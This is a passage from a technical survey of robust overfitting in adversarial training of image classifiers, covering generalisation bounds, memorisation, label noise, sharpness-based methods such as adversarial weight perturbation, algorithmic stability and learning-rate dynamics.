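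Yin and colleagues tested the effect of dimension by shrinking the digits to 196 pixels and enlarging them to 3,136, rescaling the pixel values so that each image kept the same l2 norm. The gap grew with the number of pixels, which agrees with the theory. But the enlarged images had fainter pixels, and the attacker could still change each one by the full ε, so the attack was stronger relative to the image. The result therefore doesn't show that higher resolution alone makes robustness harder to learn.

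The answer also depends on the measure of complexity. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the size of the largest set of points that they can label in every possible way. Yin and colleagues cite a proof that the VC dimension of linear classifiers does not increase under attack, so a bound based on it would suggest that robust learning needs no extra data for these classifiers.

### Extending the bound to deep networks

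Adversarial attacks make generalisation bounds for deep networks harder to prove. The usual proof compares two similar networks layer by layer on the same inputs, but under attack each network has its own worst-case inputs, which change whenever any layer changes.

Xiao and colleagues solved this with what they call an intermediate adversarial example. Take two networks and one image, and suppose that the worst-case loss of network A is higher than that of network B. At A's worst input, B's loss can't exceed B's own worst case, so the two networks differ there by at least as much as their worst-case losses do. A single shared input is therefore enough to bound the difference. For a network with l layers and a maximum width of h, this leads to a complexity of at most a constant times

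$$M_1 M_2 \cdots M_l \;\, (B+\epsilon)\;\, h\, \sqrt{\frac{l\log l}{n}}$$

where B limits the size of the inputs and Mⱼ limits the Frobenius norm of layer j (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). This form holds for l1 and l2 attacks. For l-infinity attacks, the full theorem has an additional factor of √d, the same dependence that Yin and colleagues found for linear classifiers.

The bound is useless as a numerical guarantee. Xiao and colleagues report that it exceeds 10⁹ for VGG networks on CIFAR-10, although the difference between two error rates can't be more than 1. They instead use it to identify which quantities might matter, especially the product of the layer norms divided by the margin on the training images. This ratio was larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training across the VGG networks they compared.

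They then measured four gaps for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10. Each is training accuracy minus test accuracy, in percentage points.

| | Gap on clean images | Gap under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.45 | 0 |
| Adversarial training | 26.34 | 58.90 |

The zero appears because the ordinary network failed on every attacked image. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise from 10.45 to 26.34 points to larger weight norms, since neither figure involves an attack at test time. They attribute the further rise to 58.90 points to the attack, since the network is the same in both measurements. This division is reasonable, but it assumes that an upper bound is proportional to the actual gap, which no theorem establishes.

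Xiao and colleagues tested the role of the norms more directly by varying weight decay, which is in effect an l2 penalty. Stronger weight decay narrowed the robust generalisation gap, which was smallest for settings between 0.003 and 0.007. It also raised the training error, until at 0.009 the network misclassified 90% of both training and test images, no better than guessing among ten classes. They suggest that networks with small weights can't fit the attacked training images, so adversarial training pushes the weights towards larger values that generalise poorly. They describe this as a hypothesis that still needs large-scale tests.

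None of these results predicts robust overfitting. The dimension, the perturbation budget and the number of images stay fixed during training, so only the weight norms and margins could change the bounds. Even if a bound rises, the gap doesn't have to grow. The Gaussian lower bound can't explain the late decline in robust accuracy either, because a network's best and final checkpoints were trained on the same images.

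### The law of robustness

More data won't help a network that can't represent a robust classifier. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites work that attributes the difficulty of robust generalisation to this kind of limit on expressive power, and studies a related result called the law of robustness.

Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness concerns a function's Lipschitz constant L, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. When L is small, a small perturbation can't change the output much. They proved that, for a broad family of distributions, fitting n noisy data points in d dimensions while keeping L below a fixed constant takes at least on the order of nd parameters. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million. This is only a rough scale, because the law omits a constant factor and its assumptions may not hold for photographs.

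A later version covers any distribution on a bounded region, but gives the much weaker result that L must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d). This hardly constrains L when the data has thousands of dimensions. With 50,000 images and 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is 1.0035, and doubling the number of images raises it only to 1.0038.

More and colleagues connect the law to the robust generalisation gap, measured in squared loss and under l2 perturbations of size ρ. If the labels contain random noise with variance v, no function can have an expected test loss below v. A function that fits the noise has a clean training loss R below v, and an attack can raise that loss to at most (√R + Lρ)². The gap is therefore at least

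$$v - \left(\sqrt{R} + L\rho\right)^2$$

If v is 0.25, the fit is perfect and Lρ is 0.1, the gap is at least 0.24. But with no attack, the same formula gives 0.25. The result describes overfitting to noisy labels, which also happens in ordinary training, so it doesn't explain why attacks make the gap larger.

More and colleagues also show that, over all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, an attack at most doubles the Rademacher complexity of the loss, whatever the dimension. This differs from the √d term for linear classifiers because the class of all such functions is already so rich that an attack adds little to it, whereas linear classifiers with small weights start from a low complexity. When they consider only functions with a small loss, which are closer to what training produces, their bound on L does depend on the size of the perturbation.

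### When more data widens a different gap

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that more training data pushes robust and standard models further apart in some simple settings, although the statistical account suggests it should bring them closer together. They measure the difference between the two models' losses on clean test data when both are trained on the same examples, and call it the cross generalisation gap.

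In their version of the Gaussian model, each weight of a linear classifier can range from −W to W. The standard learner gives every feature a weight of W or −W, with the sign estimated from the training data. The robust learner's loss also increases by ε for each unit of weight, so this learner sets a feature's weight to zero unless the feature's average signal in the training data is larger than ε.

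When the true signal in every feature is weaker than ε, noise in a small sample often pushes the measured signal above ε, so the robust learner still uses some features. As the data grow, the measured signals settle at their true values and the robust learner drops every feature, while the standard learner becomes more likely to get the signs right. Chen and colleagues prove that, in this case, every added example widens the cross generalisation gap.

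If the true signal is stronger than ε, the gap widens at first as training examples are added, then eventually shrinks to zero. It starts to shrink later when the data are noisier or when ε is closer to the strength of the signal. If the noise is twice as large as the signal and ε is 90% of the signal, the theorem implies that the gap keeps widening up to at least 18 examples.

This doesn't contradict Schmidt and colleagues, because the cross generalisation gap is measured on clean data and can move in the opposite direction to the robust generalisation gap. Once the robust learner has dropped every feature, it outputs zero for every example, attacked or not. It then has no robust generalisation gap, but its disadvantage on clean data is close to its maximum.

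## Does the network memorise its adversarial training examples?

A shortage of data can explain why a robust generalisation gap exists, but not what the network learns from the data it has. Networks with a large gap still classify clean test images well, although one would expect ordinary overfitting to reduce clean accuracy too. Li and Li ask why this happens. They call the combination "clean generalization and robust overfitting", using "robust overfitting" to mean the gap.

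### Robustness only near the training images

Li and Li prove with a simple construction that a network can easily resist attacks on its training images while remaining vulnerable on new ones. They start with an ordinary classifier that labels clean images correctly but fails under attack. They then draw a ball around each training image, containing every perturbed version the attacker may make. The new classifier outputs the training image's label inside its ball and the original classifier's label everywhere else.

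The patched classifier never fails on an attacked training image, because the attack can't leave the ball. It also keeps its accuracy on clean test images. Li and Li assume that images of different classes are more than twice the budget apart, so a test image inside a ball has the same label as the training image at its centre. But most new images lie outside the balls, where the classifier is as easy to fool as before.

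Each patch only has to measure the distance to one training image and switch on when that distance is small. For N training images with D values each, the patches add roughly N × D parameters, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, which is the same scale as in the law of robustness.

Robustness everywhere can require far more parameters. Li and Li prove that, for some data distributions that meet the same assumptions, the number of parameters must grow exponentially with D for robust test error to fall below a fixed constant. These networks divide the input space into regions and are linear within each, so a network's size limits how intricate its decision boundary can be.

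This is a worst-case result, and the problem may be easier for photographs. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) proves that, if the classes are well separated and the data quality and perturbation level are suitable, infinitely many large networks have almost no adversarial training error and still do well on attacked new examples. The paper concludes that robust overfitting is avoidable, although some robust generalisation gap is not. Whether a network that fits its attacked training images almost perfectly is also robust on new ones therefore depends on which solution training finds.

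### How training can end in memorisation

Li and Li use artificial data so they can follow training step by step. Each example consists of several patches. One patch carries a signal of strength α that points one way for positive examples and the opposite way for negative ones. The others contain random noise. The attacker can weaken the signal by up to ε, which is only slightly less than α, but can't change the noise.

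The learner is a two-layer convolutional network whose units raise their positive inputs to a power q. Let U measure how well the network has learned the signal, and V how well it has fitted the noise in a particular training example. Its margin is

$$\alpha^q U + V \;\text{ on the clean example,} \qquad (\alpha-\epsilon)^q U + V \;\text{ under attack.}$$

If α is 10, ε is 9 and q is 3, the attack cuts the signal term from 1,000U to U.

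Li and Li prove that training goes through three stages. The network first learns the signal until it can classify clean examples. Learning of the signal then almost stops, because clean examples now have a low loss and attacked ones contain too little signal for the network to learn much more from them. The network keeps fitting the noise until it can recognise every training example by its noise, even when the attacker has removed most of the signal, and robust training error is then close to zero.

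A new example has different noise, so the noise the network memorised in training doesn't help classify it. The network still classifies the example correctly from its signal when there is no attack, but the robust error is at least about 50%, no better than guessing between the two classes.

The proof makes memorisation easier than it is in practice because it doesn't let the attacker perturb the noise. In Li and Li's simulation, a network trained on 20 examples had 100% robust training accuracy, 98.5% clean test accuracy and 17.5% robust test accuracy. But α and ε were both 10, so the attacker could erase the signal completely, and no classifier could have exceeded 50% on attacked new examples. The simulation therefore demonstrates memorisation only in a setting where no robust solution existed.

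Other assumptions about the data lead to the opposite result. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) assumes that each class has both robust features, which survive an attack, and fragile ones, which don't. In this setting, ordinary training relies on the fragile features, while adversarial training provably learns the robust ones and achieves good robust test accuracy. Whether adversarial training memorises its examples seems to depend on how much useful signal the attack leaves.

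### Evidence of memorisation in image classifiers

Li and Li also trained 34-layer Wide ResNets of four widths on CIFAR-10, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Width factor | Clean test | Robust training | Robust test | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.56% | 64.19% | 43.39% | 20.80 |
| 2 | 84.92% | 79.82% | 43.74% | 36.08 |
| 5 | 85.83% | 97.37% | 46.25% | 51.12 |
| 10 | 86.05% | 99.57% | 50.08% | 49.49 |

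Increasing the network's width factor from 1 to 5 added 33 points of robust accuracy on the training images but only 3 on the test images. This fits the idea that a network needs much less capacity to be robust near its training images than to be robust everywhere. The widest network gained another 4 points on the test images, even though robust accuracy on the training images was already close to its maximum.

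On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, Li and Li's three smallest networks gave every digit the same label after adversarial training, although they classified digits accurately after ordinary training. A network 12 times the original size reached 99.30% robust accuracy on the training set and 77.96% on the test set, and one 16 times the original size reached 99.50% and 83.43%.

Another of their measurements bears more directly on the patches in the construction. For each image, they looked for the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the pixel values, among the perturbed versions the attacker could produce. As adversarial training on CIFAR-10 went on, this slope fell around training images but rose around test images, so the network was becoming less sensitive to perturbations only near the images it had seen.

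*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested how much a network can memorise by replacing the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, which a network can fit only by memorising individual images. A Wide ResNet trained with TRADES still reached almost 100% accuracy on the attacked training images. Plain PGD training failed to converge, because the gradients of its loss change abruptly as the weights move. PGD training could also fit the random labels when it started with the loss on clean images and gradually shifted to the loss on attacked images.

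Some networks trained on random labels had lower values of measures such as the l1 norm of the weights, relative to the margin, than networks trained on true labels. A low value therefore doesn't guarantee a small robust generalisation gap, which is a problem for explanations based on the size of the weights.

### Do attacks make the labels wrong?

The studies above show that networks can memorise attacked images, but they don't explain why this would reduce robustness on test images late in training. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) attributes the reduction to the labels. Adversarial training gives a perturbed image the label of the original, even if the perturbation has made the image more ambiguous.

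Suppose an attack changes a picture that is certainly a cat into one that is a cat with 90% probability. If the training set contained many such pictures, labels drawn according to these probabilities would differ from "cat" for a tenth of them. Dong, Liu and Shang count this as 10% label noise. They prove that, under smoothness assumptions, the noise rate p is likely to satisfy

$$p \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} \;-\; \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M \;-\; \frac{c}{\sqrt{N}}$$

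Here q is the data quality, the average probability that a clean image's assigned label is right. L limits how fast the true label probabilities change as the image changes, σₘ and σ_M are the lowest and highest curvatures of those probabilities, and c depends on the confidence level required. For small budgets, the bound rises with ε and with the ambiguity of the clean images. If every clean image is unambiguous, q is 1 and the bound is negative, so it doesn't show that there is any label noise.

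"Noise" is a slightly misleading word here, because every picture in the cat example still has its most probable label. The problem is that training treats that label as certain.

The best evidence for this account comes from an experiment in which the adversarial perturbations stayed fixed during training. Dong, Liu and Shang perturbed each of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then trained a new network on the results in the ordinary way. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the new network clearly overfitted. Training on the unperturbed images produced no overfitting, and neither did training on images with random Gaussian noise of radius 80/255, which they chose to make the test error comparable. Evidently, a perturbation causes this overfitting only if it pushes the image towards another class.

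Two further experiments are consistent with the bound. Robust overfitting disappeared at small perturbation budgets, and also at a budget of 8/255 when the training set contained only images that an ensemble of networks classified with high confidence.

In ordinary training, label noise can produce double descent over training time as well as over network size. Dong, Liu and Shang looked for the same pattern in adversarial training by training a Wide ResNet at a fixed learning rate for far longer than usual. Its robust test error started to fall again after 1,000 epochs. In a medium-sized network the error fell and then rose without falling again, and in a small one it only fell. They conclude that robust overfitting is the early part of a double descent, whereas Rice and colleagues had treated the two as separate. The distinction makes no practical difference when training for 200 epochs.

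If overconfident labels cause the decline, better labels should prevent it. Dong, Liu and Shang relabelled attacked images with a mixture of the original label and the softened predictions of a previously trained robust network. They chose the mixture that best fitted attacked validation images, without considering robust overfitting, and that mixture also prevented robust overfitting best.

### Has the trainer become too strong for the attacker?

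*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) traces the cause to the contest between the part of the algorithm that updates the weights (the "trainer") and the part that perturbs the images. It uses the distinction between robust and non-robust features from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). A useful but non-robust feature helps to predict the label of a clean image, but an allowed perturbation can make it point to the wrong label. A faint texture common in cat pictures could be such a feature.

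While the learning rate is high, the trainer and the attack are in balance and robustness stays roughly level. Lowering the learning rate lets the trainer fit finer detail, and the attack becomes too weak to balance it. The network can then memorise non-robust features of the attacked training images, which lower the training loss but don't generalise to new images. The paper proposes restoring the balance by changing the strength of either side, and reports that all three methods it tests greatly reduce robust overfitting.

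This explains why the decline so often follows a cut in the learning rate. But the cut can't be necessary, since Rice and colleagues saw a decline on SVHN before any cut, and Dong, Liu and Shang saw one at a fixed learning rate. A looser version of the explanation, in which the trainer can be too strong from the start, is consistent with both observations.

The memorisation explanation may also be consistent with the experiment with fixed perturbations, since perturbations that don't adapt to the network are a very weak attack. They add features of a wrong class without changing the label, so a network that memorises them learns to associate those features with the wrong label. On this reading, the label-noise and imbalance accounts describe much the same error.

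The label-noise and imbalance accounts make different predictions about stronger attacks. If label noise causes the overfitting, a larger perturbation budget should increase it by making the labels worse. If imbalance is the cause, strengthening the attack just after the learning rate drops should reduce it. Studies that find milder overfitting at small budgets don't show which account is right, because they keep the budget constant throughout training.

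*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* instead proposes that the network loses features shared by more than one class, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. These features help a network withstand attacks, but they also raise the score of the wrong class. Once training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on shared features and more on class-specific ones, and by memorising individual images. Robust test accuracy then falls because the lost features generalised. Softer labels should preserve these features, since such labels don't set the target for every other class to zero. Dong, Liu and Shang's relabelling results therefore support this account as well as their own.

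A University of Sydney thesis, *Exploring Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, removes individual factors from training and traces the trigger for robust overfitting to the natural data. It argues that some features may resist attacks on training images but not on test images, so a network that relies on them becomes more robust only on the training set. Without an independent way to identify such features, this explanation comes close to restating the generalisation gap.

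### Does removing hard or easy images help?

Dong, Xu and colleagues also blame unsuitable labels, but they focus on hard images, which lie near a decision boundary. Some perturbed versions of such an image don't warrant a confident label. The network memorises the label anyway late in training, which they believe distorts the boundary for new images.

One study trained two networks from different random starting points and ranked the training images by their loss under attack. The rankings had a Kendall coefficient of 0.85, meaning the networks put about 92% of all pairs of images in the same order. Rankings from two different architectures were also very similar. An image's difficulty therefore depends largely on the image itself, though this doesn't show that memorising difficult images causes the decline in robust test accuracy.

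If the network memorises hard adversarial examples, removing those images should reduce robust overfitting. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Robust overfitting still occurred when they removed high-loss images at about epoch 100, before robust test accuracy began to decline, but it disappeared when they removed low-loss images from the start of training. Most of the harm came from images whose loss became low only after the learning rate dropped. Yu and colleagues infer that when the network already handles an image well, attacks on it are too weak for the network to learn anything useful from them.

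Other results favour removing the hard images. Dong, Xu and colleagues tried Co-teaching, in which each of two networks filters out images with suspect labels for the other. Under AutoAttack, the late decline shrank from 5.90 to 1.11 points and the best robust accuracy rose from 47.74% to 49.60%. Under ten-step PGD, however, the best accuracy fell by 1.4 points. They attribute the method's weaker results to the loss of training data. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also finds that hard examples make overfitting more severe and that giving them less influence reduces it.

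The results conflict partly because the papers define difficulty differently. Liu and colleagues use an image's average loss over training, while Yu and colleagues sort images by their current loss. An image whose loss stayed high for 100 epochs before the network memorised it is hard by the first measure and easy by the second. Removing low-loss images stops the network from fitting any image closely, including those with a high average loss, so Yu and colleagues' result is compatible with the claim that memorising hard images is harmful.

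Removing high-loss images at epoch 100 didn't help Yu and colleagues, which is harder to explain. Their filter may not have removed the same images as Co-teaching. A cleaner test would rank the images once by average loss, then compare the effects of removing equal numbers of high-loss, low-loss and randomly chosen images.

Yu and colleagues' remedy keeps the low-loss images but prevents the network from fitting them too closely. On CIFAR-10, it applies to any image with a loss below 1.5, meaning the correct label gets a probability above 22%. With ten classes, the network may still misclassify some of these images, so low-loss images aren't necessarily easy. One version scales up the loss of these images, and another perturbs the weights in the direction that raises that loss.

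The table compares the remedies under AutoAttack, all with 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 and an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Dong, Xu and colleagues' own method, temporal ensembling, penalises predictions that differ from a running average of earlier ones.

| Training method | Source | Best robust test accuracy | Final | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | Dong, Liu and Shang | 47.35% | 41.42% | 5.93 |
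| Relabelling | Dong, Liu and Shang | 49.05% | 48.80% | 0.25 |
| Plain PGD | Dong, Xu and colleagues | 47.74% | 41.84% | 5.90 |
| Co-teaching | Dong, Xu and colleagues | 49.60% | 48.49% | 1.11 |
| Temporal ensembling | Dong, Xu and colleagues | 50.59% | 49.62% | 0.97 |
| Plain PGD | Yu and colleagues | 47.99% | 42.08% | 5.91 |
| Loss scaling | Yu and colleagues | 28.12% | 26.93% | 1.19 |
| Weight perturbation | Yu and colleagues | 50.70% | 50.32% | 0.38 |

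Loss scaling seemed to work very well against 20-step PGD, with robust accuracy of 56.90% at its best and 56.87% at the end of training. Under AutoAttack, both figures were more than 28 points lower, well below those for plain PGD training. Yu and colleagues used this version only to test their explanation, but the lack of decline is weak support for it because the network had so little robustness to lose.

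The other four remedies all finished between 48% and 51%, although they were based on different explanations, so a remedy's success is poor evidence for the theory behind it. All four may work by keeping the network from becoming too confident about its training images. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) measured this for weight perturbation. In plain adversarial training, the share of training images with a loss below 0.5 (a probability above 61% for the correct label) grew to more than 40% after the first learning-rate drop. With weight perturbation, it was 20% at epoch 200. But weight perturbation also favours solutions where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, so its success could equally support an explanation based on the flatness of the loss.

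## Do sharp minima and unstable updates cause the gap?

Some explanations attribute the gap to optimisation, specifically to the weights that training reaches and how much the trained model depends on individual training images. The best known concerns sharpness, which is how much the robust loss (the loss on attacked images) rises when the weights change slightly.

Sharpness should matter because the best weights for the training images aren't quite the best for new images. This small mismatch is enough to cause a high loss on new images if the loss rises steeply around the trained weights, but it does little harm if the loss is nearly flat there.

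### Measuring sharpness

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measure sharpness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(\theta+\nu,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]-\max_{\delta} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

Here θ is the weights, ν is a random change to them and δ is the perturbation of the image. In each layer, the size of ν is at most a fixed fraction, up to 0.5, of the size of the weights. Stutz and colleagues average the result over test images. They also define a worst-case version that uses the most harmful ν, for which a fraction of 0.005 already raises the loss quickly.

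The limit is relative because a network can compute the same function with weights of different sizes. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight of 1 and then by another weight of 1. Changing these weights to 10 and 0.1 gives the same output, but adding 0.1 to the second weight now doubles the output instead of raising it by 10%. Adding 10% of the second weight's own value raises the output by 10% in both versions.

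The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, another common measure of sharpness, fails this test. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and its largest eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. For one adversarially trained network, this eigenvalue was 1,990. It fell to 505 when Stutz and colleagues scaled the network's weights up and rose to 7,936 when they scaled them down, but robustness did not change. They found no correlation between the eigenvalue and robustness.

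Measuring sharpness also requires a new attack for every change to the weights. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, note that two earlier studies instead reused adversarial examples made for the original network. These examples are too weak against the changed network, and neither study found the expected link between sharpness and robust generalisation.

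### Flatter networks tend to have smaller gaps

Wu and colleagues used fresh attacks and did find a link between sharpness and the gap. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. The loss around the weights stayed flat and the gap stayed small until robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103. The loss then became sharper as the gap grew, and the run ended with 84% robust accuracy on training images and 43% on test images. They saw the same pattern with other architectures, datasets and learning-rate schedules, and under l2 attacks.

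Wu and colleagues then compared plain adversarial training with four alternatives, including TRADES, early stopping and training with extra unlabelled images. All four had smaller gaps and flatter loss landscapes than plain training, and the methods with the smallest gaps had the flattest landscapes.

Early stopping had the smallest gap and the flattest loss but not the highest robust test accuracy, because training stopped when robust training accuracy was only about 60%. Wu and colleagues conclude that flatness improves test robustness only if the network has also fitted its training images well.

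Stutz and colleagues found a similar correlation over a wider range of methods, including data augmentation, weight decay and label noise. But they compared sharpness with robust test loss, which doesn't always move with robust accuracy. Late in training the robust test loss reached about 4, whereas giving all ten classes equal probability would produce a loss of 2.3. Most of the excess came from images that the network misclassified with high confidence. Label smoothing and label noise reduced the late rise in loss more than they reduced the error rate.

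Confidence may produce part of the correlation. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a constant greater than 1 doesn't change its classifications, but it raises the loss on misclassified images and makes that loss more sensitive to changes in the weights.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

Wu and colleagues used their finding to design a training method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). It minimises the robust loss at the worst weights near the current ones:

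$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{v}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\delta_i} L(\theta+v,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i), \qquad \|v_l\|\le\gamma\,\|\theta_l\| \text{ in every layer } l$$

Each update has four steps:

1. PGD perturbs each image in the batch to raise the loss.
2. With these images fixed, the program moves the weights in the direction that most raises the average loss over the batch, up to the limit set by γ.
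3. It computes the gradient of the loss at these worse weights.
4. It returns to the original weights and applies the gradient there.

PGD attacks each image separately, but the change to the weights must raise the loss over the whole batch. One gradient step is enough to compute this change in practice, so with ten-step PGD each training update takes about 12 forward and backward passes instead of 11.

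AWP can favour a flat minimum over a sharp one that has a lower loss. Suppose a model has a single weight, and its sharp minimum has a loss of zero and a curvature of 100, while its flat minimum has a loss of 0.1 and a curvature of 1. Moving the weight by 0.1 raises the loss by half the curvature times 0.1², which is 0.5 at the sharp minimum and 0.005 at the flat one. Ordinary optimisation minimises the loss at the current weight, which is lower at the sharp minimum. AWP minimises the worst nearby loss, which is 0.5 around the sharp minimum and 0.105 around the flat one.

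AWP can therefore narrow the gap partly by fitting the training images less closely, which is consistent with its low robust training accuracy in Luo and colleagues' comparison.

Wu and colleagues report that AWP also makes existing methods more robust on test images. According to *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022), most of this gain comes from preventing the late decline. Small weight perturbations also raised the best robust accuracy somewhat, but large ones lowered it considerably. The paper attributes this drop to the network using up capacity to withstand the large perturbations.

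Stutz and colleagues describe AWP inconsistently. They write that it still needs early stopping, but also list it among the methods that avoid robust overfitting altogether. They do find that success depends strongly on the settings. In their plots, AWP made the loss flatter in random directions, but the loss looked particularly sharp in the worst-case directions that AWP is meant to flatten. If AWP works by flattening the loss, it doesn't seem to do so quite as designed.

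### Stability and the sign function

Algorithmic stability measures how much a trained network's loss changes when one training example is replaced. Suppose two networks are trained on sets that differ in a single image, and the expected difference between their losses on any image is never more than ρ. Then the expected generalisation gap is also at most ρ, because a training image differs from a new one only in that the network trained on it, and swapping one image can't change the expected loss by more than ρ.

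Adversarial training may be less stable than ordinary training because the attack depends on the weights. Two networks that differ slightly will train on different perturbed images, which can push them further apart. Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, call this property of an attack its expansiveness q: the largest change in the perturbed image per unit of change in the weights, ignoring very small weight changes. They prove that the expected distance between the two networks' weights after T updates is at most a constant times

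$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(2+\frac{q\,\Gamma}{\beta}\right)^{t}$$

where n is the number of training images, and Γ and β limit how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the image and with the weights. A less expansive attack gives a smaller bound. But even with no attack, the sum roughly doubles at every update and passes a billion within 30 updates, so it can't predict the size of a real gap.

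Tian and Mao trace the high expansiveness of PGD to its sign function. Suppose the gradient at one pixel is +0.0001, and a tiny change in the weights turns it into −0.0001. With a step size of 2/255, PGD now moves the pixel down by 2/255 instead of up. For the loss under a sign-based attack like this, their bound approaches a constant proportional to ε√d as the training set grows, rather than zero, where d is the number of pixel values.

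They tested this by replacing sign(g) with tanh(γg), which changes smoothly from −1 to +1. For a gradient of 0.0001, γ = 100,000 gives almost 1, the sign function's value, while γ = 10 gives 0.001. On CIFAR-10, robust overfitting appeared with γ = 100,000 but not with γ = 10. Lowering γ narrowed the gap and reduced the error on clean test images. The gap followed the same trend on CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

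However, networks trained with a low γ remained vulnerable to ordinary PGD, even on their training images. The same happened when Tian and Mao used the raw gradient. For small gradients, a low γ makes the attack's steps much shorter as well as smoother, so the network trains against a weaker attack. A weaker attack should leave a smaller gap even if smoothness has no effect, since a network with no robustness has no gap. Separating the two effects would require a smooth attack as strong as PGD.

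A further experiment by Tian and Mao suggests that overfitting doesn't require the sign function. They tested a family of attacks with a parameter p, where p = 1 changes only the pixel with the largest gradient at each step, p = 2 follows the gradient scaled to a fixed length, and very large values approach the sign function. The gap tended to grow with p, as the theory predicts, but it exceeded 30 points for nearly all values from 1.3 upwards. Robust test error also rose late in training at p = 2, where the attack doesn't use the sign function.

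Other stability bounds are even harder to connect to the gap. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) restates one with a term that doesn't shrink as the training set grows. The researchers who derived the bound attribute robust overfitting to this term. In the *PRBench* version, however, the term is still positive when the perturbation budget is zero, so it doesn't explain why attacks make the gap larger.

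### The perturbed images become harder to learn

As training changes the weights, it also changes the attacked images the network learns from. To test how hard these images are, Tian (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, took a network partway through adversarial training and used PGD to attack it on every training and test image. He then trained a new network from scratch on the attacked training images, using standard training, and tested it on the attacked test images.

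On CIFAR-10, the new network's test error was 6.06% when the attacked network was untrained, close to the 4.13% for clean images. When the attacked network came from epoch 200, the error was 24.89%, although the perturbation budget was the same. In a repeat with five runs per checkpoint, the error rose from 3.6% to 27.68% between epochs 80 and 120, just as robust overfitting began. Elsewhere the thesis gives 11.38% for epoch 80, but the rise is large with either figure. On MNIST, where robust overfitting didn't occur, the error stayed low throughout.

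Tian explains this through what he calls local dispersion. He makes two copies of an image, adds a different small random noise to each, attacks both, and measures how far apart they end up. This distance grew during adversarial training. When it is large, a training image and a similar test image can look quite different after the attack, so learning one helps less with the other. Tian proves a bound on the new network's gap that increases with local dispersion, but he doesn't know why the dispersion grows.

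Stronger weight decay lowered both the new network's error and the original network's robust generalisation gap. The experiment changed weight decay, which may affect the error and the gap separately, so it doesn't show that one causes the other. Tian describes the relationship as a correlation.

### What happens when the learning rate drops

Xu and Zhang (2026), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, model how the gap changes during training. Networks normally train by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which estimates each gradient from a random batch and carries over part of the previous update. Different batches would have led to different weights, so Xu and Zhang describe the weights at each moment as a cloud with a centre and a spread. They use a PAC-Bayesian bound, which limits the average test loss over such a cloud. In simplified form,

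$$\text{robust test loss} \;\le\; \text{robust training loss} + \text{bias} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i\sigma_i^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{2\tau}\sum_i \ln\sigma_i^2 \;+\; \text{other terms}$$

where λᵢ is the curvature of the loss in direction i, σᵢ² is the spread of the cloud in that direction and τ is a positive constant. The bias depends on how far the centre of the cloud is from the point where they measure the training loss. The other terms include the size of the weights.

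The variance term, ½Σλᵢσᵢ², is the extra loss from random movement along steep directions. The entropy term, which contains the logarithm, penalises a narrow cloud because the weights then depend more precisely on the training data. The table shows the effect of reducing the learning rate by a factor of 10.

| Term | Just after the drop | While the rate stays low |
|---|---|---|
| Robust training loss | Falls | Keeps falling |
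| Bias | Little change | Roughly level, with occasional spikes |
| Variance term | Falls about tenfold | Rises gradually |
| Entropy term | Rises by about 1.15/τ per direction | Roughly level |

Xu and Zhang argue that the fall in the variance term outweighs the rise in the entropy term, which would explain why robust test accuracy jumps just after the first drop. As training continues, the variance term grows again and robust test accuracy declines.

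The learning rate also limits how sharp the loss can become. If the curvature in some direction is too high, each update overshoots the minimum by more than the last. With the momentum of 0.9 that Rice and colleagues used, the highest stable curvature is 3.8 divided by the learning rate, or 38 at a rate of 0.1 and 380 at 0.01. After the first drop in the learning rate, the weights can therefore move into sharper regions where updates would have been unstable before. This could explain the threshold that Rice and colleagues inferred, and why their SVHN networks, which started at 0.01, began to overfit before any drop.

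To estimate the terms, Xu and Zhang trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with drops at epochs 100 and 150. Between the two drops, the highest curvatures rose by a factor of 4 and the variance of the gradient noise by a factor of 2. They credit both with the rise in the variance term, but their formula for a settled cloud gives the noise a larger role:

$$\lambda_i\sigma_i^2 = \frac{\eta\, g_i}{1-\kappa}\left(2-\frac{\eta\lambda_i}{1+\kappa}\right)^{-1}$$

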